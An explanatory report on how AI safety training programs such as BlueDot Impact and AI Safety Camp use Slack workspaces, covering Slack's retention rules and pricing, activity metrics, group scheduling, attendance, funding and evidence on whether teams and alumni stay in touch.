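# How AI safety training programs and remote research camps use Slack, and what happens to the workspaces afterwards

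## What a program workspace is and how its survival can be judged

AI safety training programs prepare people to work on preventing harm from advanced AI systems. They include BlueDot Impact's online courses, the project teams of AI Safety Camp and SPAR, the MATS research fellowship and ARENA's engineering course. Programs last weeks or months, and participants often live in different countries. AI Safety Camp's tenth edition ran online from January to April 2025, according to the organizers' *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*. *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, their earlier fundraising appeal, said that people could take part from their own time zone while studying for a degree or working a day job.

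A cohort like that (the people who go through a program at the same time) needs a place where someone in Manila can leave a question for a teammate in Chicago who is asleep. Many programs use Slack, a commercial chat service for companies. Staff open a private workspace around the start of the program and invite everyone in. Over the following weeks, people use it for announcements, questions about the readings, drafts and arranging calls. After the program ends and people disperse, the workspace can stay open for years because someone has to decide to close it.

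### The parts of a workspace

A workspace is one organization's separate area on Slack, with its own members and settings. Conversations take place in channels. Any full member can find, join and search a public channel. People can join a private channel only if an existing member adds them, and only its members can search its messages. Every workspace has a general channel that all full members join automatically and cannot leave. A message and its replies form a thread. Outside channels, members can send direct messages to one person or, according to Slack's glossary, to a group of up to eight others. People can archive a channel they have finished with, which closes it to new posts.

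MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes a guide for its teaching staff with a workspace layout that would suit most training programs. The layout has public channels for announcements, questions, resources and each class session, plus a private channel for each project group and another for the teachers. Most project work therefore happens in channels that even students in other groups can't see.

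By default, any full member can invite others, though administrators can require approval for each invitation. According to Slack's *Invite new members to your workspace*, a shared invitation link works for 30 days and for up to 400 people, and anyone who has the link can use it. One link is therefore enough for a camp, but a course with thousands of graduates needs several.

On paid plans, administrators can also invite guests, who see only the channels they are added to. Single-channel guests are free, up to five for each paying member, while a guest in several channels costs as much as a full member. Administrators can set a date on which a guest's account deactivates automatically. This would suit a mentor who advises one team for three months, but the mentor would lose access on that date even if the team still had questions.

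Staff can also automate posts. Slack's *Automations* describes a template for a recurring message, in which the user sets a date and frequency, writes the text and picks the channel. Programs can use this for weekly check-ins. If nobody turns the prompt off, it may keep appearing long after everyone has stopped answering.

### What Slack keeps and what it charges

On the free plan, members can read and search the last 90 days of messages and files. Slack hides anything older and deletes it once it is a year old, according to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces*. The deletions began on 26 August 2024. A workspace that upgrades gets back hidden messages less than a year old, but nobody can restore what Slack has deleted, according to Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces*.

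Slack's old limit on free workspaces suited quiet groups better. Until 2022, Slack capped a free workspace at 10,000 messages and 5 GB of files, whatever their age. Slack's *Everything that you need to know about our first price change* presented the 90-day window as a gain for the majority of active free teams, and for busy ones it probably was. A small camp that had written 6,000 messages and then stopped could still read all of them under the old cap. Under the present rule, if such a camp ends on 30 April and nobody posts again, a participant who returns in August finds empty channels, and by the following May Slack has deleted everything. Owners can prevent the loss by exporting the public channels, which every plan allows. Exporting private channels and direct messages requires one of the more expensive plans and an application to Slack.

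Paid plans keep everything by default. In June 2026, Slack listed Pro, its cheapest paid plan, at $8.75 per user per month, or $7.25 when paid annually. Business+, the next plan up, cost $18, or $15 when paid annually. Pro's month-to-month price had been $8 until September 2022.

Under its billing policy, Slack charges for owners, administrators, full members and guests with access to several channels only while they are active. After a member has gone more than 28 days without using Slack, the company credits the account for the unused part of the billing period. If a member leaves halfway through a 30-day month, Slack credits $4.38 of the $8.75 charge. The credit can only be used for future Slack bills, and it expires if the customer gives up the paid plan. Inactive members can still access the workspace, according to Slack's *The difference between inactive and deactivated billing status*,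 and the charge resumes when they do.

Slack gives eligible charities the Pro plan free for workspaces of up to 250 members and an 85% discount for larger ones. Applicants need recognized charitable status, so a volunteer study group that isn't a legal entity has no obvious way to qualify. Exclusions include alumni groups, political organizations, private foundations, and any organization that tries to influence public opinion. Schools and colleges are also excluded, though some can apply to a separate education program.

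The figures below are the monthly cost of Slack's Pro plan for a camp of 159 people (the number who took part in AI Safety Camp's ninth edition) and for a community of 5,000.

| Workspace | List price, paying monthly | List price, paying yearly | With the charity discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 people, all active | $1,391 | $1,153 | free |
| 5,000 people, all active | $43,750 | $36,250 | $6,563 or $5,438 |
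| 5,000 people, 1,000 of them active | $8,750 | $7,250 | $1,313 or $1,088 |

At list price, Slack costs about $5,565 for a four-month camp. The yearly rate is lower per month but requires paying $13,833 in advance, and unused months are refunded only as credits. The camp could instead pay about $236 a month by making 27 people full members and the other 132 single-channel guests, but the guests would see only their own team's channel.

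The large community's bill depends on how many people open Slack in a given month. If 4,000 of the 5,000 members have stopped opening it, the bill automatically falls by four fifths. Reading counts as use, so a graduate who looks in once a month costs as much as one who posts all day.

Slack's free tier for charities covers up to 250 members, and two camps of 159 people in the same workspace would exceed that with 318. If Slack counts dormant accounts toward the limit, the program would have to pay about $209 a month once the second camp joins, even if only the newcomers are active. Organizers could avoid the charge by opening a new workspace for each camp or deactivating the previous cohort's accounts, but either would separate newcomers from alumni. The charge is small, but a program with two staff and no spare money may well prefer to avoid it.

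Keeping an unused workspace is cheap by comparison. If every member of a paid workspace goes inactive, Slack bills for one member, so preserving the whole archive costs $8.75 a month.

### What an administrator can measure

Slack collects statistics on workspace activity, and administrators can see some of them on every plan. Slack defines a monthly active member as someone who has read or sent at least one message in a channel or direct message over roughly the past four weeks. It separately counts members who posted. The two counts can differ widely. In a workspace with 800 active members and 40 who post, most active members only read, and an organizer who reports only the first number makes it sound as if many more people are taking part in discussions.

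Automated posts can also mislead. A workspace's message total excludes posts from apps and bots, but the count for a single channel includes them. A separate column counts only messages written by members. A channel's "last active" date is the date of its last message, and the definition does not exclude scheduled prompts.

How much an administrator can see depends on the plan. According to Slack, the free plan shows an overview of the workspace, Pro and Business+ add figures for individual members and public channels, and only Enterprise plans cover private channels. Since project teams often talk in private channels, a program on the Pro plan can't see which teams are still writing to each other. The closest figure it has is the split of messages between public channels, private channels and direct messages across the whole workspace. Salesforce's *Analyze Member Activity*, a training unit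 from Slack's parent company, treats a high share of direct messages as a sign that most of the work has left the channels. In such a workspace, quiet channels are weak evidence of how much people are talking.

### Three things "still alive" can mean

People who call a program's Slack alive or dead may mean any of three things. Channel activity means people still post and reply in the shared channels. Team continuation means a project team keeps working together after the program officially ends, on any tool. Lasting contact means individual alumni still talk, tell each other about jobs or start something new together.

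Members of a team can keep working together and stay in touch after their Slack channel goes quiet. In an invented example, four people in Nairobi, Warsaw, Toronto and Melbourne form a team at an online camp and use a private channel from January until the camp ends on 30 April. On 6 May the member in Warsaw posts a link to a shared document in the channel. Nobody replies there, because the member in Toronto has already started a group on the messaging app Signal. The four hold a call every second Sunday, submit a workshop paper in September and stop in November, when two of them start new jobs. Eighteen months later the member in Nairobi hears of an opening and writes to the one in Melbourne, who applies.

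No one has posted in the channel since 6 May, and on the free plan it looks empty from early August. But the team worked together for half a year after the camp, and one of its friendships was still useful two years later. Judging the camp by its Slack would miss the paper and the job lead.

A busy workspace doesn't prove that its earlier teams still exist, because new people may be joining every month. Some workspaces also go silent because the organizers planned it. MIT Sloan, for example, removes students from a course's workspace 30 days after the end of term, so silence after that doesn't show how well the course went.

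For a program that exists to start research, whether its teams continue seems the most relevant measure. People probably use channel activity because it is far easier to count.

### The kinds of evidence

Slack's own statistics would be the most direct evidence, but by default only administrators can see the detailed figures. Even if a program published all its statistics, they would cover only channel activity and omit the invented team's Signal group.

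Program documents, such as handbooks and application pages, are public and often specify which channels exist and what they are for. However, they only record what was planned. A handbook may include an instruction to post an update every Friday, but it doesn't show whether participants did.

Organizers' retrospectives give a closer account of what happened, since the writers were there and usually know which teams carried on. But the writers also have reasons to present the results favorably. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* mentions published papers and funded follow-up research, and also announces that applications for the next edition are about to open. *Funding case AI Safety Camp* said that the tenth edition depended on readers' donations. These incentives don't make the claims false, and readers can check a named paper or grant. A general statement that most teams are continuing deserves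 less weight, particularly in the month after a camp ends, when continuing is still mostly an intention.

Alumni surveys can show whether teams continued and whether members stayed in touch, which message counts cannot. Their main weakness is that people who still feel attached to a program are more likely to open its email, so a survey with a low response rate will tend to overstate how many stayed in touch. Independent evaluators are also hard to find in a small field. Arb, a research consultancy, assessed AI Safety Camp by surveying participants and tracking what became of them. It disclosed that its directors were alumni of the camp and that it had invited the camp's organizers to comment on the report before publication. Arb also set out to measure how many new researchers the camp produced, which does not show whether teams stayed in touch, since someone can become a researcher without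 speaking to their old team again.

The last source of evidence is directories kept by third parties. AISafety.com, a site that collects resources for newcomers to the field, lists online communities and labels how active each one is. A preview copy of the listing, *In-person AI safety communities*, rates the AI Alignment Slack, a large general workspace, as very active. This rating has some value because it comes from someone other than the workspace's owners, but it isn't backed by a message count, covers only channel activity, and can go out of date. Bryce Robertson, who works on the site, described a plan to review all the communities every three months and perhaps ask their organizers for an update every six. Even on that schedule, a workspace could fall silent a week after a review and keep its old label for most of the next three months.

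## BlueDot Impact: one workspace for thousands of course graduates

BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It now has 20 staff, mostly in San Francisco and London, and runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. In November 2026 it offered four courses, each taking 25 to 40 hours, which people could take in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks.

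The Technical AI Safety course takes 30 hours, spread over either six days or six weeks. For each of its six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join around eight peers on a two-hour Zoom call led by an AI safety expert, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. Each group spends about 12 hours talking in total. People on the six-day version have only those few days to get into the habit of using their group's Slack channel before the course ends.

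Graduates can keep using the workspace after their course, alongside people from later rounds. BlueDot has run courses monthly since 2025, so newcomers arrive regularly.

### Counting the graduates

BlueDot's pages give very different totals for the people it has trained, mainly because some of the pages are old. BlueDot used to run its AI safety courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, which advertised a community of over 2,000. A short profile by BlueDot Impact gives over 5,000 people trained and $35 million raised, while BlueDot's *About us* page gives over 10,000 and $71 million. BlueDot raised $25 million in 2025, up from $5 million the year before, so the profile probably dates from late 2025 or soon after.

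BlueDot's home page listed over 6,000 alumni on 20 March 2026 and 10,000 by November, an increase of roughly 500 people a month. An employer profile of BlueDot Impact lists over 7,000 people trained.

The year-by-year history in *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. The last figure matches the running total, so adding all four would count thousands of people twice. The first three could be yearly totals, which sum to 4,800, or running totals. Either way, BlueDot's total was below 5,000 at the end of 2024.

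It is less clear what someone has to do to count as trained. In the AI alignment rounds that BlueDot started in March and June 2024, between 67% and 74% of participants attended the last session before the project phase. If the 10,000 includes everyone who started a course, and attendance has stayed at that level, around 7,000 people would have got that far. The number of people using the workspace may be higher or lower, since people can drop out of a course and stay on Slack, or graduate and never open it again.

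### From application to channel

In 2022 the course's organizers, who founded BlueDot that year, were looking for a contractor to take over their software. Their latest round had 520 participants. They kept records in Airtable, an online database, and connected it to Slack and Google Calendar through Make, a service that passes data between applications. Forming the groups took two more programs and a lot of staff time.

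First, a Python script used numerical scores to sort people into clusters with similar backgrounds. The script wasn't connected to Airtable, so staff had to run it separately. Participants and facilitators entered the hours they were free in a web app. A second program then split each cluster of about 50 people into groups of about six participants and one facilitator, searching for a time that everyone in each group could make.

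A cluster with 43 participants and seven facilitators, for example, needs seven weekly slots and might form six groups of six and one of seven. Sorting participants by background first keeps a machine learning engineer out of a group of beginners. But it makes scheduling harder, because a participant in Sydney can only join groups in their own cluster, even if a group in another cluster meets at the perfect time.

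Airtable then listed each participant's group, and the Make automations could use that list to set up Slack and the calendar. In the summer 2021 round, participants joined a private channel for their group and received a recurring calendar invitation with a Zoom link. A round of 520 people would need about 87 groups, drawn from around 12 clusters, with a channel for each group.

The organizers estimated that forming groups for a round of about 500 people took 80 hours a week for two or three weeks, or two to three hours of staff time per group before anyone had met. They spent another five to ten hours a week moving people who couldn't make their usual session.

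By March 2024 BlueDot had built its own tools for collecting availability and scheduling groups, and it has since published the code for both. Jones (2024) explained in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that applicants in that round confirmed their place by entering their free hours. Some entered only a single free hour for a two-hour session, so BlueDot changed the form to require longer blocks. The scheduler matched people on availability and experience. Applications closed on 7 February and the course started on 3 March. Of the confirmed participants, 93% attended their first session, an icebreaker.

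Participants used the course hub, a website with the readings and links to Slack, Zoom and their group's shared document. In the icebreaker, facilitators introduced Slack as the place to meet other participants, discuss the material and ask questions about the field. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* suggested that facilitators post the discussion norms their group had agreed on in the group's channel. It directed facilitators to send their own suggestions to a channel named #alignment-mar24-facilitators, so at least some channels belonged to a single round. Others were open to the wider community.

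Letting participants change groups themselves saved the most staff time. At the start of 2023, staff needed five to ten minutes to move one participant, according to BlueDot Impact. In March 2024 participants made 1,052 requests to switch, which at that rate would have taken between 88 and 175 hours. The course hub handled 85% of them automatically. The remaining 158 or so were harder, usually because the participant couldn't make any of the available sessions, and staff had to decide whether to overfill a group or put someone in at the wrong level.

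Switching also loosened the connection between a group and its channel, because someone who changed sessions for a week discussed the readings with a different group. Jones thought BlueDot had struck about the right balance between flexibility and stable groups, though some participants complained that only two or three regulars were left in their groups.

In 2026, applicants still enter their availability and BlueDot still looks for a group that suits them. Groups have around eight people, slightly more than in 2022, and the courses are much shorter than the March 2024 one, which ran for about three months including projects.

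### What people used Slack for

In March 2024 most feedback about Slack was positive, and participants generally found it useful for coordination and networking. Some spent a lot of time in the wider discussion channels, while others rarely left their own group's channel. Members of the liveliest groups swapped resources and arranged to meet in person, but in the quieter groups people mostly wrote about joining the next call. BlueDot didn't publish how many groups were of each kind, and it's quite possible that most were quiet.

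Facilitators had more to read, and one complained about how long it took to go through the whole facilitator channel and work out which messages mattered. BlueDot's teaching fellows, who each led several groups, presumably had the most to read, since each group added another channel.

Over the round, staff also had to handle about 250 requests from participants on Slack and 300 by email, or roughly 46 a week if they came evenly over 12 weeks. These figures exclude general chat, course feedback and questions to facilitators. The most common topic was switching groups, often because that part of the course hub had broken. So many of the Slack requests to staff had little to do with community, and a working website would have prevented them.

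Participants increasingly answered each other's questions, which Jones said had saved staff a lot of time. BlueDot preferred questions in channels to emails and direct messages because other people could search for the answers. It had also begun testing a chatbot trained on some of its earlier replies. Staff wanted to analyze the requests in more detail but hadn't found the time, and neither Slack nor their email system made it easy to export them.

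BlueDot did not use Slack to measure engagement either. It counted people as highly engaged if they had missed at most one session. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) mentions reviewing their Slack activity only as something to try in future. Someone who missed two sessions would therefore not have counted as highly engaged, even if they answered questions on Slack every day.

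A lot seems to have depended on the facilitator in the next round, in June 2024. Participants told BlueDot Impact in interviews that they appreciated facilitators who answered questions on Slack, started conversations and pointed out other parts of the workspace, such as the #opportunities channel. Pointing these out matters in a large workspace, where newcomers may never look beyond their own group. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out, but none replied, so the interviews cover only people for whom the course had worked reasonably well.

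Participants were each supposed to research a case study and teach it to a partner. One interviewee said people in their group hadn't used their channel to agree who would take which case, and some arrived with the same one. In an August 2026 guide for BlueDot Impact, Chris Strahle, who has led biosecurity groups, described a routine that addresses this problem. Participants divide up the options at the end of the previous call, while everyone is present, and two days before the session Strahle posts a Slack reminder asking them to confirm their choice.

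Strahle also uses the channel before the first call, posting a personal introduction and asking participants to spend five minutes writing their own. Strahle asks anyone who hasn't prepared for a session to reschedule and explain on Slack what got in the way. All of this gives participants reasons to post, but nearly all of those reasons end with the last session, so the channel naturally goes quiet unless somebody in the group supplies new ones.

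### Attendance and the cost of reshuffling

The March 2024 course had a learning phase and then four weeks of projects. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that attendance fell from 74% at the last learning session to 54% at the first project session and 39% at the final one. About 36% of participants submitted a project.

This was better than in BlueDot's previous alignment course, in March 2023, when an estimated 44% attended the last learning session and 17% submitted a project. More people were still working than attended the project sessions, since some skipped them to meet their facilitator one to one or get on with the work.

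BlueDot blamed part of the drop on its decision to reshuffle the groups before the project phase. Staff had wanted to put people with similar projects together, but the change meant that participants had to get to know new people at a new time, just as the work became less structured. One facilitator said that the old groups had formed a bond that would have kept people involved, and that far more people dropped out of the new groups. The reshuffle also made extra work for staff, who received another wave of questions and requests to switch.

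For the June round, BlueDot Impact kept people in the same group throughout, expecting this to strengthen their sense of connection and accountability. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that half of the participants submitted a project. But BlueDot had also introduced templates for proposals and write-ups, examples of successful projects, and more explicit weekly goals, and Jones was unsure which of the changes had helped. Keeping groups together probably helped somewhat, given how many people had complained about the reshuffle, but the figures can't show how much.

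Attendance at the last learning session was 67%, lower than in March, perhaps because the course had gained an extra week. Jones's June retrospective gives the March figure as 71% instead of 74% and doesn't explain the difference, so attendance fell by either four or seven percentage points.

As groups shrank, BlueDot also disbanded some of the smallest and moved their members elsewhere, which frustrated participants and facilitators. One group got little warning and no chance to carry on. Disbanding small groups may have been sensible for the course, since three people can struggle to sustain a good discussion. But the people who still attend in week six are the most likely to keep working together later, and splitting them up makes that less likely.

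### What graduates get besides channels

According to BlueDot's profile, alumni can choose to be listed in a directory on a site called AI Safety Connect. Slack doesn't provide this kind of directory well. Graduates also get access to the Slack workspace, which BlueDot describes as curated, and to question-and-answer sessions and networking events.

A directory is useful for finding people who don't post. Someone looking for a graduate who works on export controls can ask in a channel, but only people who read the message can answer. A directory entry is still there when its owner hasn't opened Slack for a year. But people have to add themselves and keep their entries current, and BlueDot's profile gives no figure for how many have done so.

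Some early evidence suggests that a list of this kind can lead to jobs. Before BlueDot existed, the course's organizers kept a database of participants who had agreed to share their details. They credited it with a job offer at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and two offers at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, one of which led to a hire. The numbers are small, but there is a clear account of how employer and candidate found each other, which is missing for the Slack workspace.

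Networking calls solve a different problem, most people's reluctance to message a stranger. For BlueDot Impact's *Networking for impact in AI Safety*, staff used registration details to pair people for eight minutes at a time. Each person could meet up to seven others in an hour, or a few fewer allowing for the time it takes to change rooms. The call gets two people talking without either having to write first, and Slack is a convenient place to continue if they want to.

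The organizers had tried something similar inside Slack in 2021, with a channel called #virtual-coffee. Each week an app named Donut paired the channel's members at random for a conversation. Some participants got career advice this way, but the free version could match only 24 people, and the paid one would have cost $479 a month for 199 users, which the organizers decided was too much.

BlueDot's newest offer is the Technical AI Safety Club, an always-open Zoom room launched in 2026 for alumni and current participants. BlueDot Impact's *Launching the Technical AI Safety Club* describes a room with no agenda or schedule, where people can drop in whenever they want to talk about technical safety. Spoken conversations can wander more than threads usually do, and nobody has to think of something worth posting first.

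The difficulty is getting enough people to come. BlueDot's invitation, written before the room opened, promised that somebody would usually be around at any hour. If 30 people each came for an hour a week at random times, a visitor would find someone there about 16% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take nearly 400 such visits a week. In practice, far fewer visits would be enough because people would learn which evenings are busy, but then the club would have a schedule after all. BlueDot had already struggled to attract people to its coworking sessions in June 2024, when so few signed up that it planned to drop the sessions unless it could find a better format.

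BlueDot also opened a community for people who had finished its self-paced Future of AI course, which takes less than two hours. The launch event was open to anyone BlueDot had ever admitted to one of its other courses, according to BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI Community Launch*. A separate space makes sense because people who take the self-paced course have no group or facilitator, and thousands of them could easily swamp a workspace where members expect some shared background.

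### Job leads, debate and careers

*Technical AI Safety*, a page meant to attract applicants, says that job leads, collaboration opportunities and technical debate appear daily in the community Slack. This is plausible, since there would be more than three posts a day if 1% of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni posted once a month. The workspace had an #opportunities channel in 2024, BlueDot advertised for project judges on Slack that year, and *In-person AI safety communities* rates the workspace as very active.

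It is also a modest claim, since staff could satisfy the part about jobs by posting one vacancy every morning, and a few dozen enthusiasts could keep up a daily debate while thousands of other members read nothing. To judge whether the workspace works for graduates in general, we would need to know what share still read it a year after their course and how often questions get a reply. BlueDot says many people stay connected long afterwards but doesn't give a number.

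Graduates who have written about the course mostly praise things other than Slack. BlueDot Impact published five testimonials from the March 2024 round, and only one, by Simon Mylius, mentions Slack. Mylius, who had led an engineering team, described a strong sense of community in the Slack channels and in the groups. BlueDot chose these testimonials, so they show what a satisfied graduate might value but not how common the experience was. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, by a software engineer, credits the unit on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, with changing what the engineer was working on.

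The end-of-course survey from March 2024 is a better guide, because BlueDot sent it to everyone it had accepted, including people who dropped out. Asked what they had found most valuable, 63% of respondents mentioned the readings and exercises, 50% the group discussions, 24% contact with other participants, and 9% feeling part of a community. The question was open-ended, so people who liked the community may have named something else first. Still, for most participants Slack seems to have been a convenience that came with the course.

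The less favorable comments are mostly about missed connections. Some of the June 2024 interviewees would have liked more networking, though none mentioned the networking events BlueDot had held. A few had enjoyed meeting other participants in person, but mostly after happening to come across someone nearby. In a workspace with thousands of members, there may well be another graduate in the same city, and a well-kept directory would do more than another channel to help them find each other.

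BlueDot has much stronger evidence about its graduates' careers than about Slack. It says on its home page that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months, but it doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of people it asked. Its most detailed figures are for the 2022 alignment course. In May 2024, BlueDot reported that the share of that course's participants working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. Staff searched for all 342 participants online and sent them a survey, and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time, compared with 18 at the start.

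According to their applications, 85 of the other 105 already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner or do better work. The remaining 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. By that estimate, the course brought at most about 6% of participants into the field. That is a good result for a course that cost £440 per student, but BlueDot made the estimate itself and had no comparison group of similar applicants who didn't take part.

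Even if the course did change those 20 careers, Slack was only one of many possible reasons. Participants had also read the curriculum, talked to a facilitator every week and met people with the same interests. Today's graduates may also get a grant or an introduction to a hiring manager, since BlueDot looks for promising people during its courses and recommends them. In any count based on membership, a graduate who applied for a job after hearing about it from a BlueDot employee would look like a success for the workspace, even if they only saw the job in #opportunities later.

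BlueDot could find out fairly easily by asking each graduate who changes jobs where they first heard of the opening and who encouraged them to apply. Until it does, the best-documented link between its community and particular jobs is the old database of participants, which is credited with three job offers.

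## AI Safety Camp: self-run remote teams

AI Safety Camp, first held in 2018, leaves much more to its participants than BlueDot does. People join a small team and spend about three months on one project, such as an interpretability experiment or a campaign to pause AI development, rather than discussing readings with a facilitator. The organizers help the teams form, and after that the teams mostly run themselves.

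### From proposal to final presentation

Each camp starts with project leads, who each propose a project, pick a team and run the project. For the eleventh edition, leads had to apply by 28 September 2025. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organizer and had until 19 October to improve their plan. Leads of research projects needed some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier camp, but the idea didn't have to be their own. The organizers considered whether the project could plausibly make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, and whether it might speed up AI capabilities.

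AI Safety Camp opened applications for 27 projects on 1 November, and people had about three weeks to apply. Project leads then had until 21 December to choose their teams. In earlier editions, the organizers reviewed applications themselves. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, this took more time than any other part of running the camp, and reviewers were often unsure whether an applicant suited a specialized project, while project leads usually had a clear idea of whom they wanted to work with.

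The camp opened with a weekend on 10 and 11 January 2026. Teams were then scheduled to work on their projects from 12 January to 19 April and give final presentations from 24 to 27 April. Members had to work ten hours a week, or 140 hours over the 14 weeks, and join a weekly team meeting. If the meeting takes an hour, members do the other nine hours of work outside it, so teams need a way to write to each other between meetings.

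The eighth edition, from March to June 2023, had 14 projects and also asked for ten hours a week. The ninth opened applications for 29 projects. *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, by Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, set that edition's minimum at five hours a week, or about 75 over the whole camp, though leads could still favor applicants with more time. The tenth edition received 405 applications for 32 projects.

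Weekly meetings seem to help people keep going. Chris Leong took part in the 2020 camp and returned to lead a project on AI advisors. In a comment on the fundraising page for the camp's eleventh edition, Leong described several occasions when the next meeting was the reason for finishing work that could have waited until the next day.

### Which tools the teams used

It isn't clear whether AI Safety Camp has a Slack workspace. The organizers told applicants to expect regular communication with their teammates between meetings, both in *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* and in the call for applicants for the ninth edition. Neither call specifies a chat tool, and the call for project leads for the eleventh edition doesn't either. The camp doesn't appear to have published a description of any shared workspace.

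The organizers did choose the tool for the ninth edition's final presentations, which they held on Zoom. Teams gave ten-minute talks in five blocks, each followed by breakout rooms for questions, according to *AI Safety Camp final presentations*. The organizers gave feedback on project plans mainly by commenting in the shared documents. Applicants with a question about a project contacted its lead directly, using details at the bottom of the plan. *AI Safety Camp 2024* gives an email address for general questions and for anyone who couldn't reach a lead.

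Each team in the eighth and ninth editions also had a team coordinator, who scheduled meetings and checked progress on tasks. The lead could also do this job. The camp didn't list setting up a group chat among the coordinator's duties, though it would fit naturally with them.

Teams in the ninth edition had to pay for any software themselves, because the organizers couldn't reimburse subscriptions. For the tenth, *Funding case AI Safety Camp* proposed $2,000 for "software etc" in both its smaller and larger budgets. Four months of Slack at list price for a camp the size of the ninth would have cost nearly three times that. A ninth-edition team on a free Slack workspace would have lost access to its messages from the opening weekend around 12 April, two weeks before it presented its results.

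Some conversation also moves to places that neither the team nor the camp controls. One former participant started spending time at EleutherAI, an online research community, because their mentors were often there. Large teams may also split up. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes a team of ten with one subteam in the US and another in Europe. The American members mainly worked on individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. This arrangement makes scheduling easier, but it probably also gives the two subteams less reason to talk to each other.

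### Remote or in person

The early camps met in person. The fourth went virtual when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and the yearly camp has mostly been online since then. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Charlie Steiner (2022), an independent alignment researcher, asked a sample of participants and mentors about the experience. Steiner was surprised that they didn't care whether they met in person. They tended to think they would prefer the remote version, though they hadn't tried both.

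Steiner took this as a strong argument for remote projects, because they are much cheaper and easier to organize, and suggested that all kinds of teams experiment with Google Docs and Discord, another chat service. The evidence is fairly weak, though. People who sign up for an online program have usually already decided they are willing to work online, and Steiner thought the result might be specific to machine learning projects.

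Ellen, who coordinated the program, agreed that remote work might suit machine learning but suspected that conceptual research benefits from spontaneous conversation and scribbling on flip charts. A former participant who later commented on Arb's assessment imagined that one of the camp's main benefits, the encouragement to see yourself as a researcher, would work 20 times better in person. Neither had a comparison to support their view. For the tenth edition, the organizers let teams that wanted to meet apply to stay at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, for all or part of the camp, according to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*.

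According to the interviews, the camp can manage without close supervision because participants made the decisions about their projects and didn't seem to mind. Most mentors at the time put in few hours. Steiner compared the typical mentor to an occasional "shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report.

Steiner had listed forming lasting groups as one possible purpose of a camp. But after the interviews, Steiner attributed 35% of the camp's value to people testing whether research suited them, 30% to showing future employers what they could do, 15% to the research itself, and the remaining 20% to everything else, including lasting groups. Ellen broadly agreed with these weights for the first five camps, but added that connections had mattered a lot for some alumni's careers and were hard to separate from the other benefits. One participant, a 61-year-old writer who had joined a team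 designing a role-playing game about AI, expected some of the friendships to last long after the camp.

### Two organizers for 159 people

The ninth edition had 159 participants, more than any before it, and the smallest staff, Linsefors and Ellen. They told prospective leads that a project would be "totally in your hands" and that the organizers were "just there at the start." A half-hour weekly check-in with each of the 29 teams would have taken almost 15 hours a week, which helps explain this hands-off approach.

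Much of the organizers' work comes before the camp. They give individual feedback on every proposal, which Linsefors called the biggest bottleneck in the system. They also spend more than half of their time on general communications and logistics, according to a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*. The cheapest budget for the tenth edition, $58,000, would have paid two people for four months, without continuous support for teams during their projects. A $313,000 budget included a third organizer, longer contracts and stipends for participants.

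A shared workspace could work well for announcements, but with so few staff, the organizers couldn't realistically follow what more than two dozen teams were saying. If a lead stopped replying, the other members would have to notice and tell the organizers. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an organizer acknowledged that with more staff, the camp could have helped leads run better projects.

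The camp is short of staff mainly because it lacks money. Some of its grants came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed, the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to pay it back. In June 2023 they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the next camp as volunteers.

In January 2024 the organizers warned that the ninth edition might be the last. Their appeal raised $65,500 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, after they asked for two more weeks to avoid canceling the tenth edition. In another appeal a year later, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen set a goal of $300,000 and raised $45,115. This was just over the $40,000 needed for two organizers and 25 projects, but short of the $70,000 needed for a third organizer. By then Linsefors had decided to take a break from organizing,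 and in a later donation drive AI Safety Camp was still looking for money to hire a replacement.

For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match donations until 31 March 2026, with up to $90,000 remaining. More money would have let the organizers plan further ahead.

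Ellen thought this kind of stability made for better camps, and considered the third and fourth editions the worst. The third took place in a Spanish hotel while Ellen was burned out, and the fourth moved online in a rush. Both ran on very little money. Repeated crises probably also make it harder to look after alumni, because a workspace needs someone to admit newcomers and answer questions between camps, and the organizers often didn't know whether they would still have jobs.

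The organizers were still in touch with some former participants. When a reader suggested asking alumni for money, an organizer replied that they had already asked and that some had donated.

### What Arb found

The most detailed outside evidence comes from an assessment that the organizers commissioned from Arb, which completed it in 2024. Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp, so one of them, Gavin Leech, gave the main role to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. The other director, Misha Yagudin, was a co-author. An organizer still advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt.

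Holton and Yagudin surveyed former participants, and 24 of the 249 responded. They also looked up what 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth editions had published. They chose those editions because all three were virtual and enough time had passed for people to publish.

They tried several ways of estimating how many people had become AI safety researchers because of the camp.

| People counted | What Arb counted | Result |
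|---|---|---|
| 101 participants in editions four to six | First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp and wasn't from their camp project | 21 (20.8%) |
| The same 101 | As above, and the person plausibly changed career direction after the camp | 8 (7.9%) |
| 24 survey respondents | Said the camp was pivotal in starting alignment research | 4 (16.7%) |
| All 249 people | The same four, assuming that nobody else would have said so | 4 (1.6%) |

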